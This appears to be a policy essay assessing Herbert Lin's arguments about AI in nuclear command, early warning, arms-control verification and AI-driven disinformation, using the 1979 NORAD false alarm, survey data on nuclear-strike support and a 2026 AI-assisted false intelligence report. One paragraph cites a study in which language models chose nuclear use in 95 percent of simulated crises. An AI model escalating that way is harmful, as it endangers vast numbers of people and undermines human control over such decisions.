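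The columns are also too broad. Lin's "yes" for review time under situation monitoring is reasonable for an analyst counting new missile silos over several weeks, but the function also includes missile warning, where officers have minutes. Changing that answer to "no" lowers the score to about 3. The "usually" for checking against facts is also generous to missile warning, because the surest check comes only when the missiles arrive or fail to arrive.

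Force management has a similar problem. Lin's definition of it includes nuclear surety, the measures that prevent accidents and unauthorized use, and mistakes there are not low-stakes. Lin says AI should be assessed one function at a time, and judging by the table, the functions should probably be divided further.

Lin also sees a chance in surety for AI to strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, including their debt, drug use and mental health. AI could flag worrying records for a human reviewer, or recognize authorized people by the way they walk. But rare problems produce many false alarms, as Lin's 2008 committee found in searches for terrorists. Suppose 10 people out of 10,000 are unsafe, and a program catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Reviewers would have to clear about 500 innocent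 people. That is manageable in peacetime, but a gate that wrongly kept out a launch crew during an attack would be a more serious failure.

### Predicting what an adversary will do

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation accepts that a computer should never decide to use nuclear weapons, but wants military planners to use AI to study escalation. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines asking a model how China would respond if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan. The model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI predicts such things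 better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

The argument depends on that "if". A weather forecaster who often says "10 percent" can check the forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. There is no comparable record of nuclear crises, so nobody can tell whether the model's 10 percent should have been 1 or 30. Judgments of intent are risky under Lin's criteria for this reason, and automation bias could lead people to trust an exact-looking figure more than they should.

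Peters's case is stronger in peacetime, when planners could use a model to find reactions they had overlooked and spend weeks debating them. But he also wants leaders to consult it "during moments of the most acute crisis". That use would put the same software in Lin's decision-making column, which scores 1, rather than his planning column, which scores 5.

### The 1979 false alarm

Lin's main historical example concerns missile warning. On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a test scenario as a massive Soviet attack. Lin, like many others, says that someone had loaded a training tape into an operational computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this account, explaining that attack simulation software, then being used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that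 months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have concluded that the simulated attack was real. A realistic simulation contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so identifying it as a simulation requires information from outside that data. His slides list this "test tape" problem among the things AI cannot fix.

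*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how officers recognized that the alarm was false. Within a minute, staff at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the data conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars detected no missiles and the warning satellites showed no launches, though both were working normally. Officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though fighters and the president's airborne command post took off.

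The officers could make this comparison because the satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine missiles sent data directly to all four major command posts, and NORAD, one of the four, also sent the others its own analysis (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). A fault in NORAD's computers could corrupt the analysis without affecting the direct feeds.

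The information that exposed the 1979 false alarm came from the warning sensors, so it was already inside the command system, which undercuts Lin's claim about the incident. An AI system that received only NORAD's processed data would probably have classified the false alarm as a real attack. One that also received the direct sensor feeds could have detected the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did. Lin's claim would hold if the simulation had entered every feed at the source.

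The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, supports Lin's argument better. The warning system itself reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Petrov later said that a real attack would not have begun with so few missiles. The sensors could not have supplied that expectation about how a war would start.

If engineers fed every sensor into a single AI system and gave officers only its conclusion, officers could no longer make the kind of comparison that exposed the 1979 false alarm. Keeping the direct sensor displays would preserve that check and meet Lin's criterion of separability.

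### New proofs and missing evidence

The test-tape problem illustrates Lin's broader claim that AI "cannot generate new facts from nothing" and only reorganizes or reinterprets what people already know. He adds that AI is no better than people at dealing with "unknown unknowns" and, unlike people, cannot intuit what lies beyond its data.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make Lin's description sound too dismissive. In May, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof fits Lin's description in a narrow sense, since it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, but nobody knew the answer before. Reorganizing what is known can produce important knowledge, and Lin's contrast with human intuition is much less convincing now.

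His point about warning still holds, because the problem there is missing evidence. Suppose a real attack is initially 100 times less likely than a test scenario leaking into the display. If both would produce the same display, seeing it leaves the odds of an attack at 1 to 100, however well anyone reasons about it. Now suppose the satellites' direct feed would miss a real mass attack only once in a thousand times. If that feed shows nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 100,000. Better reasoning can help identify which sensor to check next, but it cannot substitute for the data from that sensor.

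It is harder to judge whether AI should be used to assess an adversary's intentions. Lin doubts that AI will make these assessments more reliable, and he writes in his slides that people often cannot tell when AI has failed. A model might still find real clues to intent in records that analysts already hold, but the lack of past nuclear crises makes this hard to test.

### Forces and the Aegis example

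Lin wants to judge AI together with nuclear posture because a false warning is less dangerous for a country that does not rely on launch on warning. Lowther and McGiffin also recognize the connection, since one of their alternatives to an automated system is a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate afterward, but they worry about the Americans who would die in that strike and the damage to the command system. AI could also take away the option of waiting, because leaders would have less confidence in the missiles at sea if an adversary used AI with better sensors to find submarines.

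AI in conventional weapons could also create nuclear risks. In February 2008 the US Navy destroyed a satellite with an SM-3, an interceptor built to hit missiles. Lin says the Navy needed only to change the software and add instruments. The ship that fired it had Aegis, a highly automated air and missile defense system to which Lockheed Martin is now adding AI. Lin suggests that a Chinese early-warning satellite might detect an SM-3 launched with AI's help, and that Beijing might mistake the launch for an attack on a satellite. Because of entanglement, China's nuclear forces could depend on the satellite that appeared to be the target. The American promise to keep humans in the loop does not cover attacks on satellites.

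The scenario is plausible, but the launch would be ambiguous with or without AI. An SM-3 can hit either kind of target, and its exhaust looks the same from orbit whether a sailor or a program fired it. AI would add to the danger if it fired more often or sooner than a crew would. Before Beijing had to respond, further tracking might also show where the interceptor was heading. The example is good evidence for Lin's view that a rule covering only nuclear command leaves gaps, but weaker evidence that AI would cause the misreading.

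### Agreements about AI

Satellites could not check a limit on AI, just as they could not check interceptor software under the ABM Treaty. Inspectors would have to enter a building and examine the code actually running on a computer, and Lin thinks a determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He adds in his slides that Russia and the West disagree about what counts as AI.

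Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful and argues that critics often overstate the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as the technology changes. Much AI also comes from private companies, whose standards and tests are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them more easily than to secret programs. These are good replies to people who think AI moves too fast to regulate, but they don't give inspectors a way to check what a particular military computer is doing.

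Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, questions how much certainty a government should demand. His *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to argue that good verification avoids worst-case thinking, and that experts should prepare the technical work before a political opening appears. Panda's argument somewhat weakens Lin's conclusion, because Lin asks for high confidence and an agreement may be useful without it, depending on what a cheater could gain. A secret program that predicts part failures matters little, but one that helps find an adversary's submarines could matter a great deal.

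In his slides, Lin suggests that governments could get around the problem by sharing their concerns, promising in principle to keep people in charge, and limiting other weapons that shorten the time for a decision. He mentions anti-satellite weapons, space weapons that strike the ground, and submarine-launched missiles that fly on low, fast paths. With more time, leaders would have less reason to rely on AI. A ban on testing missiles on such paths would also be easier to verify than a limit on software, since other countries can track test flights.

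## How false or overwhelming information could push leaders toward nuclear war

Extra time helps a leader in a crisis only if good information arrives during that time. Since at least 2017, Lin has also written about the information ecosystem, which includes all the channels through which leaders and publics learn about events, from intelligence reports to social media. Unlike the cyberattacks on machines described in his 2021 book, an attack on this ecosystem targets what people believe and may not require breaking into anything.

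### An existential threat in its own right

Information warfare is the deliberate use of information to confuse or mislead an adversary and so affect its decisions. In *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, Lin and Kerr (2017) studied the kind that exploits the internet, where publishing is cheap, fast and often anonymous. They thought the United States could match any country at hacking but, like other liberal democracies, was especially vulnerable to information warfare conducted online.

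Lin (2019) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that corruption of the information ecosystem multiplied the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate change and had also become an existential threat "in its own right", because it could destroy the respect for logic and truth that self-government depends on. The same year, he co-wrote the chapter on protecting voting systems in *Securing American Elections*, a Stanford report. In 2021 he told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon was poorly placed to protect the public from foreign disinformation. He said adversaries had "weaponized our constitutional protections" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Congressional testimony*, 2021).

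GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb* called the 2019 argument "startling", and the word "existential" does seem too strong. It usually means extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Lies can ruin a democracy, but whole countries have lived under official lies for decades, and some later became democracies. Lin's claim that bad information multiplies the nuclear danger is easier to defend, because it requires only that a few leaders be wrong at a bad moment.

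### Why two million deaths can feel like 100,000

In 2020 Lin, Harold Trinkunas and Benjamin Loehrke edited *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book on how the information ecosystem affects the risk of nuclear war. Lin wrote one chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin 2020), with Paul Slovic, a University of Oregon psychologist who studies how people judge risk. The chapter begins by distinguishing fast thinking, which relies on intuition, from slow thinking, which relies on analysis. People mostly think fast, and everyday experience corrects their intuitions, but no living leader has experience of nuclear war to learn from.

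The chapter is mainly about psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to grow in proportion to the number of people harmed. If every life has equal value, two million deaths are 20 times as bad as 100,000. But feeling rises steeply with the first life and then levels off, so a threat to 88 people feels much like a threat to 87. If feeling grew with the square root of the number, for example, two million deaths would feel only about 4.5 times as bad as 100,000. Sometimes concern even shrinks as the number grows.

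Emotional numbing matters legally as well as morally because the laws of war rely on human judgment. They forbid attacks whose expected civilian deaths would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, and a planner whose feelings are numbed could approve an attack that kills millions and sincerely believe it lawful.

Slovic and Lin see numbness in American war planning. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, who reported that the expected death toll of the US war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. But Ellsberg said the toll rose because planners simply assumed hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against a growing list of targets. That sounds at least as much like bureaucratic routine as psychology, though numbness may help explain why so few people objected.

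In 1981, Roger Fisher, an expert on negotiation, proposed implanting the nuclear launch code near a person's heart, so that the president would have to kill that person to start a nuclear attack. Some people objected that this would distort the president's judgment.

Slovic and Lin think social media makes fast thinking more likely. It spreads news before journalists can check it, and it lets leaders address one another and their publics directly during a crisis.

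### What generative AI adds

Lin brought generative AI into the argument in March 2026 with an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Language models can produce huge amounts of new text, and increasingly images and video. They also require little expertise, so many more groups can attempt what once took a well-staffed agency. A forger can tailor material to the people and institutions it is meant to fool. All of this leaves leaders less time to decide, because analysts have to treat plausible false leads as though they might matter. Lin counts inflammatory posts, distractions, and true but misleading statements, as well as lies, as corruption of the information ecosystem.

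Enough false reports can keep analysts from seeing the important ones. Suppose an intelligence team can check 40 reports an hour and normally receives 40, three of them important. If an adversary adds 760 plausible fakes an hour, the team can check only one report in 20. If it picked at random, it would miss all three important ones about 86 percent of the time. Real analysts do better than that because they trust a satellite more than an anonymous video, and they can use AI to sort the reports. The harm therefore depends on whether the sorting improves as fast as the fakes do.

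In *Introduction*, an editor's preface to the same issue, Drollette (2026) writes that Lin's essay has three hypothetical scenarios, in which AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear-armed countries send about their intentions. Drollette describes Lin as a former member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock.

Fake videos could lead commanders to disbelieve a genuine message during a crisis. In March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to admit it publicly. Pakistan responded calmly. Suppose the accident had instead happened during a crisis, after a day in which fake videos of India's prime minister had circulated, some threatening an attack and others promising peace. A genuine video admitting the mistake would look like another fake. Pakistani commanders, unable to confirm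 it, might move their own missiles out of storage as a precaution. Indian satellites would detect the movement, and India's leaders would have a real reason to worry. A call on a telephone line that both armies trusted might well stop this, so Lin's older advice to keep reliable channels open seems more useful here than software for spotting fakes.

As evidence that such things can happen, Drollette cites another article in the issue, by Polina Sinovets, about October 2022. Russia was then trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro River, and it accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the story and justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. The episode was dangerous, but it is weak evidence that AI adds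 to the danger. Russia's defense minister made the accusation to Western counterparts by telephone. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected it almost at once, so if the story had any effect, it was as a threat rather than a deception. International inspectors later found nothing to support the accusation.

Experiments show that AI can persuade ordinary readers. Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested more than 8,000 Americans in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). Of those who read no article, 24.4 percent agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 43.5 percent of those who read articles by GPT-3 and 47.4 percent of those who read real foreign propaganda. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far weaker than today's models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British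 adults and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

None of the participants in these experiments were officials who could consult satellites and radars. Lin claims in his essay that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does, but the experiments don't support a claim that strong. They better support an indirect danger, in which a fake convinces the public, who then press their leaders to act.

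### Accurate numbers and the "better bomb"

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that better detection of fakes would not be enough to prevent one, because even accurate information can lead to war if it reaches a frightened leader quickly and without context. They argue that today's AI could cause a nuclear war without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm, and with people nominally still in charge.

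Their evidence is an online survey of 2,957 American adults that Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran in the fall of 2024 and reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it sooner. In most versions the bomb would also prevent any further American military deaths. One group read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other that it would kill two million. The researchers also varied how many American troops would die if the war went on, from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number.

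Later, the researchers offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. The table gives the percentage who chose each strike.

| Strike shown first | Support when shown alone | Later choice: 100,000 deaths | Later choice: 2 million deaths | Later choice: either strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6 | 28.2 | 4.0 | 32.2 |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6 | 34.9 | 5.1 | 40.0 |

Support fell by only four percentage points when the strike would kill twenty times as many people, an effect Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing. When people could compare the two strikes, support for the larger one collapsed, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent. Slovic and Lin attribute this rise to the smaller strike now looking like the "better bomb".

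The first lesson needs qualifying because people did respond to the larger death toll in some conditions. The four-point gap is an average. When few American lives were at stake, support for the two strikes was about the same, but when 40,000 were at stake, half the participants supported the smaller strike and 35.9 percent supported the larger. Similar support can also have causes other than numbing. Someone who rejects all nuclear strikes will give the same answer whatever the death toll, and so will someone who thinks Iranian civilians deserve to die. Some participants wrote comments close to the latter view.

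The second lesson also calls for caution, because Slovic and Lin's article doesn't mention that support rose to 40 percent in only one group. Among people who had first considered the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changed overall support. Part of the rise in the other group can be explained without a bias. Someone who would accept 100,000 deaths to end the war, but not two million, would reject the larger strike when it was offered first and then accept the smaller one.

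The two groups' final answers are a better comparison, because by then everyone had the same three options. Support for a nuclear strike was about eight percentage points higher among people who had started with the strike that would kill two million. With more than a thousand people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the worse option first apparently changed how people viewed the lesser one.

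That finding would matter for a president choosing from a list of prepared strikes, and for any AI system that helps draft the list, but the survey tested neither situation. Its participants were members of the public who answered for a modest payment, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. The survey supports Slovic and Lin's point that accurate casualty figures don't guarantee careful judgment. It didn't involve AI, so it leaves open how much worse AI would make things.

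In their own example of AI's role, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise. A worried and uncertain official receives the report and takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Launchers move in exercises as well as before attacks, so the report means little without a record of how often they have moved this way before. Better sensors could make this problem more common by finding more movements that are real but ambiguous. Similarly, in Lin's example of hackers in the command network, a country with good defenses would find more intrusions that it could misread.

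### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, CNN reported on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes CNN's account to four anonymous sources and says an analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with AI's help. Aircraft were already in the air when the mistake was discovered, according to *ה-AI טעה בזיהוי* (2026), a summary of the story by the Israeli outlet ynet.

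Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. The headline overstates the evidence. Boarding a ship would have been a serious confrontation, but many more decisions would have had to follow before it led to war. It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the error. Analysts have misidentified cargoes before, and nobody has shown that this analyst would have identified the cargo correctly without AI.

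The incident still supports Slovic and Lin, who link to CNN's story as an example of false machine output. No enemy planted the report, and it didn't pass through the nuclear command system, so a promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions would not have covered it. Many people were involved anyway, but they caught the report's central mistake only after aircraft had taken off in response to it. Shanahan had warned that AI in systems like these could create "false confidence" in what leaders believe about a situation, and this report is a fair example.

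P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, also thinks the popular fear is misplaced. His *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) mentions a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Singer does not expect governments to let such models launch weapons, and worries instead about arms races, miscalculation, and fighting at machine speed.

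Singer and Lin both discuss miscalculation, and the example of the Chinese ship fits either account, but they differ in what else they emphasize. An arms race can make war more likely even when both governments understand each other perfectly, since each may fear falling behind. Weapons that react to one another in seconds can escalate a fight before any report, true or false, reaches a leader. Improving the information ecosystem would do little about either danger. Lin's account is more useful for the slower part of a crisis, when officials are still deciding what has happened.

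### Protecting leaders from their own judgment

Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from "their worst impulses", even when AI adds to the pressure. Slovic and his survey colleagues would require every list of nuclear options to include genuine non-nuclear ones, and would mandate time for deliberation and organized dissent. Briefings would use simulations and personal accounts to make the harm vivid. They would also stop giving one person sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

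The survey gives a reason to doubt the first of these. Participants always had a non-nuclear option, a war they knew the United States would win, yet when 40,000 American lives were at stake, half of those offered the smaller strike still chose it. The order of the options may matter more than their number, so officials could at least avoid presenting the most destructive one first. Vivid briefings might plausibly help, but the survey did not test them, and they could backfire because pictures of dying American soldiers could push a leader toward a nuclear strike.

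Sharing the authority is the most substantial proposal. It is practical when a president is considering using nuclear weapons first, as in the survey, because there is usually time to consult. Sharing it is much harder when missiles seem to be on their way and the president has only minutes to decide. Mandatory deliberation is hard for the same reason, so both reforms would work best with Lin's proposal to give up launch on warning.

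Slovic has since concluded that procedures are not enough. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* presents his view that nuclear weapons will eventually be used if they remain, partly because AI-enabled deception can outpace efforts to check it. A constant risk would support his view, because a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century. But if safeguards halved that yearly risk every decade, the total would stay below 20 percent however long the weapons existed.
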